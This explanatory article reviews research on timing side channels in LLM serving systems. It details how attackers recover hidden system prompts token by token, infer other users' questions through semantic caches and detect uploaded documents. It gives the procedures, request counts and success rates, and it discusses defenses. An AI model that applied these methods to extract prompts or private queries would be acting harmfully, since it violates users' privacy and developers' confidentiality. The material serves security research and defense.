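# "The Early Bird Catches the Leak": timing side channels in LLM serving systems

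## Why can response times reveal another user's prompt?

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), by Song, Pang and colleagues, is a computer security paper about large language model services shared by many users. To save money, these services keep results from earlier requests and reuse them for later ones. Song and colleagues found that this reuse leaks information between users, because a service answers a request sooner when it resembles someone else's recent request. An attacker who times the answers can therefore work out what the other person sent. They used this to recover hidden system prompts (the instructions an application's developer places before every user's message), infer what other users had asked, and tell whether somebody had uploaded a particular document.

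Linke Song and Zixuan Pang are the joint lead authors in a group of ten from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of Science and Technology of China and Indiana University Bloomington. The group submitted the paper for review on 5 September 2024 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 30 September. They posted a fifth version on 21 October 2025, and by then *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* had accepted the paper. They reported the problem to the affected developers and companies in September 2024. The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, replied that the group was one of the first two to report it to them, both in the same week.

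The leak is a timing side channel. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a *side channel* as a way to infer a secret from features of a program other than its output, such as its running time or memory use, or from physical by-products such as power consumption. For example, some password checks compare letters from left to right and stop at the first wrong one. The more letters a guess gets right, the longer the refusal takes, so an attacker can find the password letter by letter. With language models, a correct guess makes the response faster instead of slower. The attacker gets all the information by timing their own requests, without seeing the victim's traffic or using the content of the model's answers.

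### Why equal beginnings can share work

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It handles a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Most services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so any user can measure the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token. TTFT includes the network delay, any wait in a queue, and prefill, so anything that shortens prefill also shortens TTFT.

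Prefill leaves behind intermediate results that are worth keeping. In each layer of the model, every token gets a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, set out the arithmetic. To compute the output at position *i*, the model compares that position's query with the keys at positions 1 to *i*, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

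*oᵢ* = *aᵢ₁v₁* + *aᵢ₂v₂* + … + *aᵢᵢvᵢ*

The attention sum at position *i* includes nothing from later positions. Suppose two prompts open with the same 500 tokens. In the first layer, the keys and values for those 500 positions are identical, because each depends only on the token and its position. The layer's outputs at those positions are also identical, since attention uses nothing later in the text and the layer's other operations treat each position separately. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and in every later layer. A change near the beginning affects the computation at every position after it, and Kwon and colleagues point out that the same token at a different position has different keys and values. Two prompts can therefore share this work only for an opening that matches exactly from the first token.

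The stored keys and values are called the KV cache. Within a single request, the server reuses them so the model doesn't have to recompute the whole context for every new token. With prefix caching, the server also keeps the entries after a request has finished, and when a new prompt begins with the same tokens, it skips prefill for the matching part. Such overlaps are common, since every user of a chatbot sends the same system prompt and many applications wrap their inputs in a fixed template. Song and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that prefix caching cuts the cost of long prompts by up to 90% and the delay by up to 85%. vLLM, another open-source serving program, grew out of the work of Kwon and colleagues. Its documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* calls the technique "almost a free lunch" because it leaves the model's output unchanged.

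How finely a server can match prefixes matters a good deal to an attacker. SGLang stores its cache as a radix tree, in which each edge holds a run of tokens with their keys and values. In an example from *SGLang* (2023), two chat sessions start with the same system prompt and then diverge. The server stores the system prompt once and splits the branch where the users' messages differ. According to *Context Language Models* (2026), a new request follows the tree along its longest matching prefix, reuses the entries on that path and prefills only the remaining tokens. The match can end at any token, because SGLang manages the cache in pages of one token each. When memory fills up, SGLang evicts the least recently used leaf first. It therefore deletes the ends of old conversations before the prefix they share, and a popular system prompt is among the last entries it removes.

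vLLM cuts the text into blocks with a fixed number of tokens. It gives each block a hash, a kind of fingerprint, computed from the block's own tokens and the hash of the block before it, so that one fingerprint stands for the entire text up to that point. It caches only full blocks. In the documentation's example the blocks hold four tokens and a new prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one. The server reuses eight of them and recomputes the other two, because the third block matches only in part. An attacker on vLLM must therefore guess a whole block correctly before anything speeds up, and Song and colleagues describe an attack by another group that worked with vLLM blocks of 16 tokens. On SGLang a single correct token is enough to lengthen the match. The attack on system prompts depends on exactly this, since it turns one impossibly large guess into a series of small ones.

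### A cache that matches meaning

Some applications put a second kind of cache, called a semantic cache, in front of the model. It stores past requests with their answers and returns an old answer when a new request is similar enough in meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of "give me suggestions for a comedy movie" and "recommend a comedy movie". A semantic cache can return the same answer to both, while prefix caching would not help because the requests begin with different words.

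*GPTCache* (Fu and Feng, 2023) describes the open-source program that Song and colleagues later attacked. GPTCache converts each incoming request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the stored requests with the closest embeddings. A separate component then scores how similar they are to the new request. If the score passes a threshold (0.8 by default, on a scale where 1 means the same), the user gets the stored answer without the model running. Otherwise the request goes to the model, and GPTCache stores the new answer.

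Semantic caching creates a much larger time difference than prefix caching usually does. A cache hit finds the needed result already stored, while a miss requires computing it. After a hit in the KV cache, the model still has to process the rest of the prompt and write a new answer, but a hit in the semantic cache skips both steps. Fu and Feng measured about 0.3 seconds for a hit on an ordinary laptop-class machine, against an average of 3 seconds for a call to ChatGPT, a difference anyone could notice without special equipment.

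A prefix hit confirms exact tokens in an exact order, whereas a semantic hit indicates only that somebody asked something similar. The cache can also match questions incorrectly. In one of Fu and Feng's tests, 39 of 876 hits returned an answer to a question that did not match. For an attacker who wants to know whether a named person has asked about a named illness, the difficulty is interpreting a fast response.

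### How large is the difference?

Song and colleagues estimate how much time the KV cache saves on one token. Their example is a model with 7 billion parameters running on an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU that can perform 312 trillion operations per second and read 1.5 trillion bytes per second from its memory.

On a miss, the GPU has to compute the token's keys and values by passing it through the model. This takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

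2 × 7 billion ÷ 312 trillion per second ≈ 0.045 milliseconds

On a hit, the GPU only loads what it computed before. Each token has a key and a value (2) of 4,096 numbers each, in each of 32 layers, at 2 bytes per number. That makes 524,288 bytes:

2 × 4,096 × 32 × 2 bytes ÷ 1.5 trillion bytes per second ≈ 0.35 microseconds

So the hit is about 130 times faster than the miss. For Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, Song and colleagues put the miss at about 0.45 milliseconds and the hit at roughly 0.22 microseconds, a ratio of about 2,000. The hit is faster on this larger model probably because groups of its attention heads share keys and values, which makes each token's entry smaller.

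An attacker has to detect the absolute time difference between a hit and a miss, which is tiny for one token even though the ratios are large. In both cases, the GPU must read all of the model's weights at least once to produce an answer. For 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, this takes about 9 milliseconds at the A100's memory speed, so a single cached token changes the total by half a percent at most. Ordinary variation in GPU speed or network delay can hide a change of that size. The estimate also assumes a fully used GPU. With a short prompt, the GPU may be able to do the extra arithmetic while it waits for the weights to arrive, which would make the real difference even smaller. The calculation gives only an order of magnitude, so finding out whether one token is detectable in practice requires measurement.

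The time saved grows with the number of shared tokens. If a new prompt shares 2,000 tokens with a cached one, the server saves 2,000 × 0.045 milliseconds, or about 90 milliseconds, of computation and spends 0.7 milliseconds loading the stored entries. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the saving would be close to a second. An attacker who already has a copy of a long document can therefore detect it easily, with one request and a rough clock. Reading an unknown prompt token by token is harder because the attacker has to repeatedly detect a difference two thousand times smaller.

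Tests on vLLM show the same pattern. Its maintainers published a security advisory in May 2025, which the vulnerability database OSV (2025) lists with a severity of "low". The testers measured how well response times separate cache hits from misses using the AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random hit above a random miss (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). With one shared token, the AUC was 0.571, according to Corgea's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*. With eight shared tokens, it was 0.99. A single shared token is hard to detect from one measurement, but an attacker can repeat the measurement and combine the results, as Song and colleagues do.

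When requests are waiting, SGLang's scheduler can serve those with the longest cached prefix first, so a cache hit may also shorten a request's wait. Another research group built an attack that exploits this ordering. The attack in "The Early Bird Catches the Leak" relies only on the computation that a hit saves.

### What the attacker needs

Song and colleagues consider two situations. In the first, a company offers a model through a public programming interface (API), and a developer uses it to run a popular application with a secret system prompt. The attacker, another customer of the same API, tries to recover that prompt, either to copy a commercially valuable product or to get around the safety instructions in the prompt. In the second, the attacker and victim are ordinary users of the same application, such as a chatbot or a document analysis tool. The application typically sends all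 users' requests through the developer's account, so the company that runs the model cannot tell those users apart. The attacker wants to know whether someone has asked about a certain topic or uploaded a certain file, and may keep watching to collect personal details.

In both cases the attacker has only black-box access. They can send requests and time the responses, but they don't know the model's architecture or weights. (The attack on system prompts requires more, including a collection of similar prompts to learn from.) In an offline phase, the attacker studies how different requests affect the timing of later ones and learns how long cache hits and misses take on such a system. Song and colleagues argue that these patterns depend mainly on how the server avoids repeating work, and much less on the particular model. In the online phase, the victim's request changes what is in the cache,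 and the attacker sends probes at intervals and records the TTFT of each. The server caches the probes too, so an attacker who repeats a probe may detect their own earlier attempt, and has to clear such traces between rounds.

The attack works only if the server answers the attacker and the victim from the same cache. A large provider runs many machines, and a probe that reaches the wrong one will miss the victim's prompt. Song and colleagues expect this to be less of an obstacle than in older attacks on cloud computers, because several serving systems schedule requests according to the prefixes they already hold. This is a reasonable argument from how the systems work, but they did not measure how often such scheduling puts the attacker and victim on the same cache at a large provider.

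The paper also assumes a stable network connection for attacks on a local server. Over the internet, delays vary by far more than the fraction of a millisecond by which one token changes the response time. The paper suggests more repetitions and cites earlier work on CPU caches in which attackers overcame such noise remotely, but leaves adapting these attacks to language models for future research. *Mirage* (2026), a later paper that proposes a defense for the KV cache, assumes a better-informed attacker who uses the timing of the full stream of tokens as well as that of the first one.

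The caches that Song and colleagues study are part of the serving software, so the same leak can appear on any hardware that runs it. They leave out side channels in the hardware itself, such as a GPU's built-in caches, data left over in its memory, and changes in its power use or clock frequency. Those attacks usually work only on particular chips.

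## How were hidden system prompts recovered, and how completely?

Song and colleagues used what they call the prompt stealing attack to recover the opening words of many hidden system prompts, but seldom a whole prompt. They tested it on a chatbot built with FastChat, an open-source program for running chat services, with SGLang version 0.3.0 behind it. The model was Llama 3.1 70B, stored with four bits per parameter instead of the usual sixteen to save memory. The attacker sent requests to the server over a local network.

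The attack recovers the hidden prompt one token at a time. Suppose the attacker already knows that the prompt begins "You are a helpful". A language model fine-tuned on other system prompts (the predictor) predicts a next token, such as "assistant". The attacker first uses the chatbot so that the server processes and caches the hidden prompt. They then send two requests directly to the model. One continues the known text with "assistant", and the other, a control, continues it with a deliberately wrong token.

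If "assistant" is correct, the first request matches one more cached token than the control, so its answer starts slightly sooner. If it is wrong, both requests stop matching at the same point and any timing difference is noise. The control helps because a general network or GPU slowdown tends to delay both requests. After a hit, the attacker adds the token to the known text and moves to the next position. After a miss, the predictor proposes another candidate.

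The attacker's request can match the chatbot's prompt because serving programs compute cache keys from the tokens alone, without including the customer's identity (*Governing the KV Cache*, 2026).

### What the attack assumes

The attacker must be able to trigger the system prompt through the application and also send requests to the same model without that prompt. Otherwise the application would put its own prompt in front of every guess, and prefix matching would never start with the guess. Song and colleagues consider this realistic because OpenAI, for example, offers both a web chat that adds a system prompt and an API in which customers write the input themselves.

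The attacker also needs a public collection of system prompts that resemble the victim's, to train the predictor. The predictor must split text into tokens with the same tokenizer as the target, because a guess only helps if its tokens match the cached ones. This requirement is fairly easy to meet. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *I Know What You Asked* that even providers of closed models publish their tokenizers, since they charge by the token.

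Finally, the attacker must be able to clear the traces of their own earlier probes from the cache. In the test bed, this took 15 ordinary requests and about five seconds. Song and colleagues did not try it on a commercial service, because the experiments could have disturbed other customers or broken the providers' rules.

### How reliably can timing confirm one token?

From a single sample (one candidate request and one control), the classifier recognized 88% of hits and mislabeled 10% of misses as hits. That is impressive for a difference of less than half a millisecond, but too error-prone for a long chain of guesses. The predictor needed an average of 5.57 guesses per recovered token, so the attacker typically has to reject four or five wrong candidates before reaching the right one. At a 10% false positive rate, there would be a 38% chance of accepting one of those wrong candidates,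 and no later guess could then match because the text before it would be wrong.

Song and colleagues therefore took ten samples per candidate and accepted the candidate if a majority indicated a hit. This raised the true positive rate to 0.99 and cut the false positive rate to 0.003. The chance of accepting a wrong candidate before the right one fell to about 1.4%.

The improvement is smaller than it would be if errors were independent across the ten measurements. In that case, requiring at least six of ten votes would give a true positive rate of about 0.996 and a false positive rate of about 0.00015. The reported false positive rate is twenty times higher, and even accepting ties would give only 0.0016 with independent errors. This suggests that the errors are correlated, perhaps because the GPU runs slowly for several seconds or because some candidates are harder to classify every time.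 If so, further repetition would help less than it would with independent errors.

The cost of the attack follows from the same numbers:

5.57 guesses × 10 samples × 2 requests ≈ 111 requests per recovered token

Song and colleagues report 111.46 requests, apparently counting only the timed ones. The attacker also has to trigger the system prompt and clear the cache. If every sample needs a fresh cache, one token takes about 56 rounds of clearing, which adds more than 800 requests and between four and five minutes. At that rate, 100 tokens would take nearly eight hours.

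The figure of 111 also leaves out the tokens that the attacker never finds. In a separate simulation to test a possible defense, Song and colleagues allowed at most 80 guesses per token. Without the defense, the attack took about 119 queries per recovered token, or 215 per token once they included the failures.

### From single tokens to whole prompts

The attack recovered 89.0% of tokens. It would be easy to read this as recovering 89% of each prompt, or 89% of the prompts, and both readings are wrong. The attacker has to get every token right in order, so a single failure ends the recovery however easy the rest of the prompt would have been. If each token had the same 0.89 chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of recovering 20 tokens in a row would be

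0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10

For 100 tokens, it would be about one in 100,000.

Song and colleagues attacked 200 system prompts. They recovered an average of 11.58 tokens, about the length of a short sentence, from the 100 prompts where the attack worked best. The average for the best 50 was 17.9 tokens, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens.

These lengths are close to what a constant success rate of 0.89 would produce, which is an average of about 14 tokens for the best half and 20 for the best quarter. The 81-token recovery is longer than that rate would predict for 200 attempts, probably because some prompts are much more predictable than others. The first sentence may be enough to show an attacker what kind of application they are facing, but an attacker trying to copy a long, carefully written prompt will usually get only its beginning.

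Song and colleagues reply that the predictor, not the timing signal, limits recovery. Their results support this, since the classifier misses only 1% of correct tokens and rarely accepts wrong ones. Most of the 11% of failures must therefore occur because the predictor never proposes the right token. A stronger predictor, trained on more prompts, should fail less often.

It is hard to say how much further the attack could go, because the tokens that are hardest to predict are often the ones worth stealing. Wu and colleagues, who attacked SGLang with a different method, recovered over 90% of tokens with fewer than ten candidates each. But the token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 requests when they had no background knowledge and 24 when they had some. They found connecting words such as "how" and "the" easy to recover, while nouns and words tied to a user's secrets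 were much harder. A system prompt made of stock phrases would therefore be easy to recover, but one unusual product name or internal code could stop the attack.

### The older figures

tianpan.co's *Prompt Cache as Covert Channel* (2026) still quotes two other numbers from this paper, an accuracy of 92.3% with 234 queries per token. Both come from the November 2024 version, and the later version replaced both the experiment and the results.

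| | November 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Llama 2 70B, 4-bit | Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit |
| Connection | Client and server on one machine | Local network |
| Clearing the cache | The server's own command | Ordinary requests |
| System prompts tested | 9 | 200 |
| One sample: TPR / FPR | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.88 / 0.10 |
| Samples per guess | 100 | 10 |
| After repetition: TPR / FPR | 0.86 / 0.05 | 0.99 / 0.003 |
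| Tokens recovered | 92.3% | 89.0% |
| Queries per recovered token | 234 | 111 |

The older experiment was easier for the attacker in several ways. No network separated the attacker from the server, and the attacker cleared the cache with a command that a well-run public service would not offer to customers. The nine test prompts came from a collection of only 69, and the predictor was trained on the other 60.

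The timing signal was much weaker. With one shared token, the AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Song and colleagues improved it a little by adding a dummy token after the candidate, then relied on 100 repetitions. The control request in the newer version probably explains part of the improvement since then. The newer figure of 89.0% comes from a larger and more realistic test than the earlier 92.3%, so the drop doesn't mean the attack became worse, and 89.0% is the figure to quote.

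### What happens on a busy server?

An attacker gets clean measurements from a test bed with little other traffic. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested what happens when other people use the server at the same time. The server ran vLLM with an 8-billion-parameter model and kept serving its real users during the tests. Abu Bakar added background programs (workers) that sent more requests, and timed test prompts before and after those prompts entered the cache.

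The main measure was an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between the average miss and the average hit divided by the typical scatter of the measurements. It fell from 0.78 with no added workers to 0.21 with two, so most of the drop came when steady background traffic began. It was 0.14 with four workers and 0.08 with eight, but these further drops were too small to distinguish from chance.

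If the attacker averages independent measurements, the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. A fall from 0.78 to 0.21 would require about 14 times as many samples. The prompt stealing attack would then need about 1,500 timed requests per token instead of 111, assuming that the signal on SGLang weakened by the same factor.

In a larger experiment, Abu Bakar varied how often background requests overlapped with the probes. The AUC fell from 0.650 with no added traffic to 0.531 at about 61% overlap, then rose slightly to 0.574 when the traffic was almost constant. Irregular bursts seemed to disturb the timing more than a steady load did, although this is only a correlation. Abu Bakar calculated that a majority vote over nine pairs of measurements would be right 90% of the time without added traffic and 56% of the time where the AUC was lowest. This assumes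 that the nine errors are independent, which may overstate the attacker's accuracy, since errors in the SGLang experiment were correlated.

Load also reduced the effect size, from 3.4 to 0.5, when vLLM ran across two GPUs on separate machines. Two small trials on SGLang were inconclusive. The effect size rose slightly under load in both, but neither change was statistically significant, and SGLang shared its hardware with the busy vLLM service even in the condition meant to be quiet. The study therefore doesn't establish how load affects the system that Song and colleagues attacked. Abu Bakar also timed complete one-token replies instead of TTFT, which makes the absolute times harder to compare.

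Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, reached a similar result on vLLM while working on a defense. They compared the TTFT of cache hits and misses for models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap grew with shared prefix length and model size, and was negligible for the smallest model. It was narrower on an H100 than on an A100, because the H100 recomputes missing entries faster. As the request rate rose, queuing delays hid more of the time saved by the cache, until hits and misses were nearly indistinguishable for every model.

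Pennas and colleagues describe the high request rates in their tests as "effectively eliminating the timing leak". That fairly describes how much the two sets of response times overlapped, but an attacker can repeat measurements or wait until traffic is low. In Abu Bakar's data, the AUC stayed above 0.5 at every level of traffic, and he warns against treating load as a defense. Neither study shows that the channel disappears in general, but they do show that accuracy measured on a quiet server with a large model is close to the attacker's best case.

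### Two other ways to read the cache

Wu and colleagues developed their attack, PromptPeek, at about the same time. It also recovers prompts token by token on SGLang, but it uses the order in which answers arrive instead of small differences in speed. It depends on SGLang's option to serve waiting requests with the longest cached prefix first.

The attacker sends a burst of identical filler requests, then the candidates, then more fillers. Each filler ends in an unlikely token, as in "Imagine you are %". The first fillers put their text in the cache and keep the GPU busy, so the other requests have to queue. A correct candidate, such as "Imagine you are an", matches the victim's cached prompt for as many tokens as the waiting fillers match the cached filler text, so it keeps its place between the two groups. A wrong candidate matches one token fewer, and SGLang moves it behind the last fillers.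 The attacker can therefore tell that a candidate is correct if its answer arrives before the second group's.

This signal is much easier to read, but it requires a scheduler that takes prefixes into account when ordering requests. According to *PEEK* (2026), vLLM serves requests in order of arrival regardless of their prefixes, so the order of its answers would be useless to PromptPeek.

PromptPeek recovered prompts far more completely. Wu and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 13B with one A100. In the experiment closest to stealing a system prompt, the attacker knew the user's input and the model's answer and had to recover the surrounding template. The attack recovered 150 of 153 role-playing templates in full, using an average of 21 candidate requests per token. On a messier set from a prompt marketplace, it recovered 102 templates in full and 78 in part, and failed on 10. The 94% success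 rate they report for that set includes partial recoveries.

Several conditions helped the attacker, who guessed with the same model that the server ran, had the model's answer as a clue, and could make thousands of guesses for one token. The reported figure of 21 candidates per token also leaves out the filler requests. Each group of fillers has to be larger than the server's maximum batch of 16 requests, and the experiment that measured this figure tested one candidate at a time, which comes to more than 700 requests per token.

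Heavy load also reduces how much text PromptPeek recovers, because new requests fill the memory and push the victim's prompt out of the cache before the attacker has finished. The average length of the recovered text stayed about the same up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second, and fell sharply above that.

*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes almost the opposite approach, assuming that the attacker already knows the template and wants what the user typed into it. The example is a medical form with six fields, including age, gender, disease history and symptoms. Because vLLM, the system attacked, uses blocks of 16 tokens, the attacker guesses a whole field at a time, estimates from the response time how many blocks matched, and moves to the next field after a hit. A model trained on real conversations between patients and doctors supplies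 likely combinations, such as an age and a disease common at that age.

Zheng and colleagues set limits that a real attacker might face: five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute, and a cache that holds 250,000 tokens. Under these limits, the best method for finding the disease history succeeded in 62% of cases, and the best method for recovering all six fields succeeded in 12.5%. Without the limits, the best rates were 67.5% and 49%, so the limits mattered far more for the complete form than for the single field. Even after recovering every field, the attacker does not know which user filled in the form.

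## How can an attacker learn what other users asked or uploaded?

An attacker can guess a question that another user asked or a document that they uploaded, submit it, and time the answer. A fast answer confirms the guess, but it doesn't reveal text the attacker hasn't guessed. Song and colleagues tested questions on a semantic cache, which matches requests by meaning, and documents on the prefix cache of a commercial service.

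### The peeping neighbor attack

The peeping neighbor attack targets other users' questions. Song and colleagues built a chatbot with LangChain, a popular framework for language model applications. They put GPTCache in front of it, with the default similarity threshold of 0.8, and used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the answers. The attacker and victim were both ordinary users of the chatbot. Semantic caches like GPTCache are common, and *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) lists AWS and Microsoft among the providers that use them.

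An attacker can easily tell a hit from a miss here, because a hit takes milliseconds and a miss takes seconds. Zheng and colleagues also found a clear timing difference when they put GPTCache in front of GPT-4o mini. The hard part is writing a probe that matches the targeted requests and no others.

In the paper's example, the attacker wants to know whether "Alice" has "heart disease". A user asks the chatbot for the agenda of a meeting where specialists will discuss Alice's treatment. The attacker doesn't know how the user worded this, so the probe has to match many possible wordings. It also must not match the same request about Alice and diabetes, even though nearly all the words are the same.

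Song and colleagues first checked whether a name and a condition change a request's meaning enough for this to work. They drew ten names and ten conditions, had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the request, and compared the similarity scores for matching and non-matching details. At the default threshold, they could recognize 95% of matching requests with a false positive rate below 0.1 when the non-matching requests differed in both name and condition, and 85% when they differed in only one.

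### Why a few probes work better than many

The attacker can't simply try every wording, because GPTCache also stores the attacker's requests. After a miss, the next probe with a similar wording gets a fast answer from the attacker's own entry, which looks just like a hit on the victim's.

Song and colleagues therefore use a few probes that are each close to many possible wordings but not too close to one another. They convert the candidate wordings into embeddings with DistilBERT, a small public language model, and rank them by their distance from the rest. They choose the most central wording first, then work down the list, skipping any too similar to one already chosen. The search stops when no candidates remain or when the false positive rate passes their limit of 0.06. The search produced five probes, and the attacker counts a hit if any of them gets a fast answer.

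Before the next round, the attacker has to clear the cache. Under GPTCache's default settings, 1,000 unrelated requests were enough. Each request misses the cache, so the model has to answer it. At three seconds per answer, sending them one at a time would take 50 minutes, though sending them in parallel would be faster. Clearing also removes other users' requests, so the next round can only detect what people ask afterwards.

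### How often was the attacker right?

In each round, the simulated victim sent five requests. One had the right name and condition, one had the right name with another condition, one had the right condition with another name, and two were unrelated. Song and colleagues tested each of these four types 500 times, with results that depended on the number of probes:

| Victim's request | 1 probe | 2 probes | 3 probes | 4 probes | 5 probes |
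|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name and condition (TPR) | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.954 |
| Right name, wrong condition (FPR) | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Right condition, wrong name (FPR) | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Unrelated (FPR) | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

(The paper's table mislabels the unrelated requests as a second "Type 3", its name for requests with the right condition and the wrong name.)

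One probe found 407 of the 500 true requests, and five found 477. Most of the gain came from the second and third probes, and the fifth found only four more requests. If the probes' misses were independent and each probe missed as often as the first, two probes would have found about 483 requests, more than all five did. The probes therefore tend to miss the same requests, probably those with the most unusual wording.

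Song and colleagues summarize the errors as an average false positive rate of 0.045 with one probe and 0.056 with five. Both averages count the unrelated requests twice, in line with the victim's two unrelated requests per round:

(0.116 + 0.054 + 0.004 + 0.004) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.045

(0.152 + 0.062 + 0.005 + 0.005) ÷ 4 = 0.056

Counting each type once gives averages of 0.058 and 0.073. Even these averages are a poor measure of how useful the attack is in practice, because adding more unrelated requests would lower them without improving the attack. For an attacker who knows that Alice is a patient and wants to learn her illness, the relevant rate is the one for requests with the right name but the wrong condition. With five probes, that rate is 0.152, nearly three times the headline figure.

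### What does a hit tell the attacker?

How far the attacker can trust a hit also depends on how likely the guess was beforehand. Take 1,000 requests of this kind about Alice, of which one in ten concerns heart disease. With five probes, the attack flags about 95 of the 100 heart disease requests. It also wrongly flags about 137 of the other 900. A hit is therefore right about 41% of the time:

95 ÷ (95 + 137) ≈ 0.41

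If half of the requests concern heart disease, a hit is right about 86% of the time. A single probe would find 44% of the heart disease requests, and its hits would be right 88% of the time, so the extra probes find more of these requests but make each hit slightly less reliable.

A miss is more informative in the one-in-ten case. It lowers the chance that a request about Alice concerns heart disease from 10% to about 0.6%, but only if the attacker somehow knows that a request about her is still in the cache.

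These calculations cover one cached request at a time. A popular chatbot's cache would hold many, and each is another chance for a false hit. If errors were independent and the cache held ten requests about other people with heart disease, the chance of at least one false hit would be 1 − 0.938¹⁰, or about 47%. With a hundred unrelated requests, it would be about 39%. The real figures would be lower if errors cluster on a few similar requests, which they may well do, but the experiment had only one victim sending five requests per round, too few to tell.

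The attacker also can't tell which Alice a request was about, or who sent it. In this example, the sender is more likely to be someone on Alice's medical team than Alice herself.

Inferring a general topic is easier than linking a condition to a person. *Mirage* tests a similar semantic cache with 40 medical topics and three models behind it. In 99.2% of cases, the attacker could tell whether somebody had asked about a given topic, compared with 50% by guessing. The attacker picked the right topic from ten in 96% to 99% of trials, and from all 40 in 54% to 62%.

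The success rate drops with 40 topics even though the timing still separates hits from misses with an AUC of 0.99. The attacker has to distinguish the right topic from 39 wrong ones, and if each comparison were independently correct 99% of the time, all 39 would be correct only about 68% of the time. The different topics were also far apart in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.445, compared with 0.835 for rewordings of the same topic. Two requests about Alice that differ only in her illness are much closer in meaning than the different topics were.

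### Replacing personal details with placeholders

To prevent this leak, Song and colleagues propose removing personal details before GPTCache searches for similar requests. Their program replaces names, email addresses, phone numbers, credit card numbers and IP addresses with placeholders, then restores the user's own details in the answer. A request about Alice and the same request about Robert would then be identical in the cache, so a hit would reveal nothing about Alice in particular. More requests could also reuse cached answers, which would save more computation.

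Their prototype finds the details with Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for detecting personal data. On 1,000 sentences from Presidio's evaluation dataset, the replacement added an average of only about 6 milliseconds, or about 4%, to the 0.14 seconds GPTCache takes for a hit. Song and colleagues measured this delay but did not repeat the attack to see whether it failed.

The listed details include names but not medical conditions. Removing the name should break the link between Alice and her illness, as long as Presidio recognizes the name every time. The attacker could still learn that somebody had asked about heart disease. The list also leaves out other details that Song and colleagues treat as private, such as a travel destination or what a company specializes in.

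Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* (PII means personally identifiable information) says developers can add their own detectors, so they could extend Presidio to cover medical conditions. But a condition is often what the question is about. If the same placeholder replaced "heart disease" and "diabetes", the cache could give a user advice about the wrong illness. Replacing names could likewise give a user an answer about the wrong public figure.

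*CachePrune* (2026) tests Presidio against an actual attack, though on a KV cache. It uses Presidio to mark sensitive tokens and then runs a probing attack modeled on PromptPeek, with 200 samples from each of three datasets. The attack recovered none of the marked tokens directly, but an attacker could still infer some sensitive content from the unmarked text around it, at rates of up to 3.2% for exact matches and 9.5% for content with a similar meaning. The result covers only tokens that Presidio marked, so it provides little evidence about details that the tool misses.

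Other defenses don't depend on recognizing personal details. The defense in *Mirage* delays hits until they take as long as misses, which left all three topic attacks little better than guessing. But it starts only after a burst of queries about different subjects, so a single well-chosen probe about Alice should not trigger it. In Song and colleagues' test, one probe was enough to find 81% of the true requests. *Governing the KV Cache* recommends a separate search index for each user, which removes the sharing.

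### Detecting an uploaded document

In the attack on documents, the attacker already has the document, so they don't need to guess how somebody worded a question. Song and colleagues wrote an application that summarizes PDF files using the API of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It extracts the text from each file and sends it to the model as a user message.

DeepSeek (2024) says that it isolates each user's cache. But the application sends all its users' files through one developer account, so they share a cache. If two people upload the same file, the application sends DeepSeek the same prompt twice, and the second is a cache hit. The attacker uploads the file like any other user, so they don't need to know how the application formats it.

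The documents are long, so the time difference is large enough to detect over the internet. DeepSeek reported that caching cut the TTFT of a 128,000-token prompt from 13 seconds to half a second. At that rate, caching would save about 1.2 seconds on a 12,000-token document and 2.3 seconds on a 24,000-token one. Song and colleagues measured 200 documents of about 12,000, 18,000 and 24,000 tokens. Cache hits stayed fast at every length, while misses slowed as the documents grew.

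For the full attack, they gave the attacker a list of 200 documents and had the victim upload 100 of them. The attacker then submitted all 200 once and counted any response faster than two seconds as a hit. Next, the victim uploaded 100 documents that were not on the list, and the attacker submitted the 200 listed documents again to measure false positives. Over five repetitions, the attack detected an average of 89% of the uploaded documents with a false positive rate of 0.05. (The paper calls the 89% "accuracy", but the procedure it describes measures the true positive rate.)

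The false positive rate is hard to interpret because the attacker's first round should have cached all 200 documents, so every response in the second round should have been fast, whatever the victim had uploaded. Song and colleagues don't explain how the earlier copies left the cache. They may have waited for the entries to expire or used a new developer account, and either would make the result plausible. The first round also included a simpler control, the 100 listed documents that the victim had not uploaded, but the paper doesn't report how often those got fast responses.

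The wait could be long, depending on the service. Song and colleagues note that entries expire after around five minutes on systems such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but unused entries on DeepSeek usually last from a few hours to a few days, according to DeepSeek's *Context Caching*. As with the system prompt attack, Song and colleagues did not try to force entries out of the cache on a live service. Without a way to do so, the attacker gets one clean test of each document and then has to wait until their own copy expires. A hit can also leave the time of the upload uncertain by hours or days.

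The same guide says that DeepSeek's cache works on a "best-effort" basis and takes a few seconds to build, which may explain some of the 11% of uploads that the attack missed.

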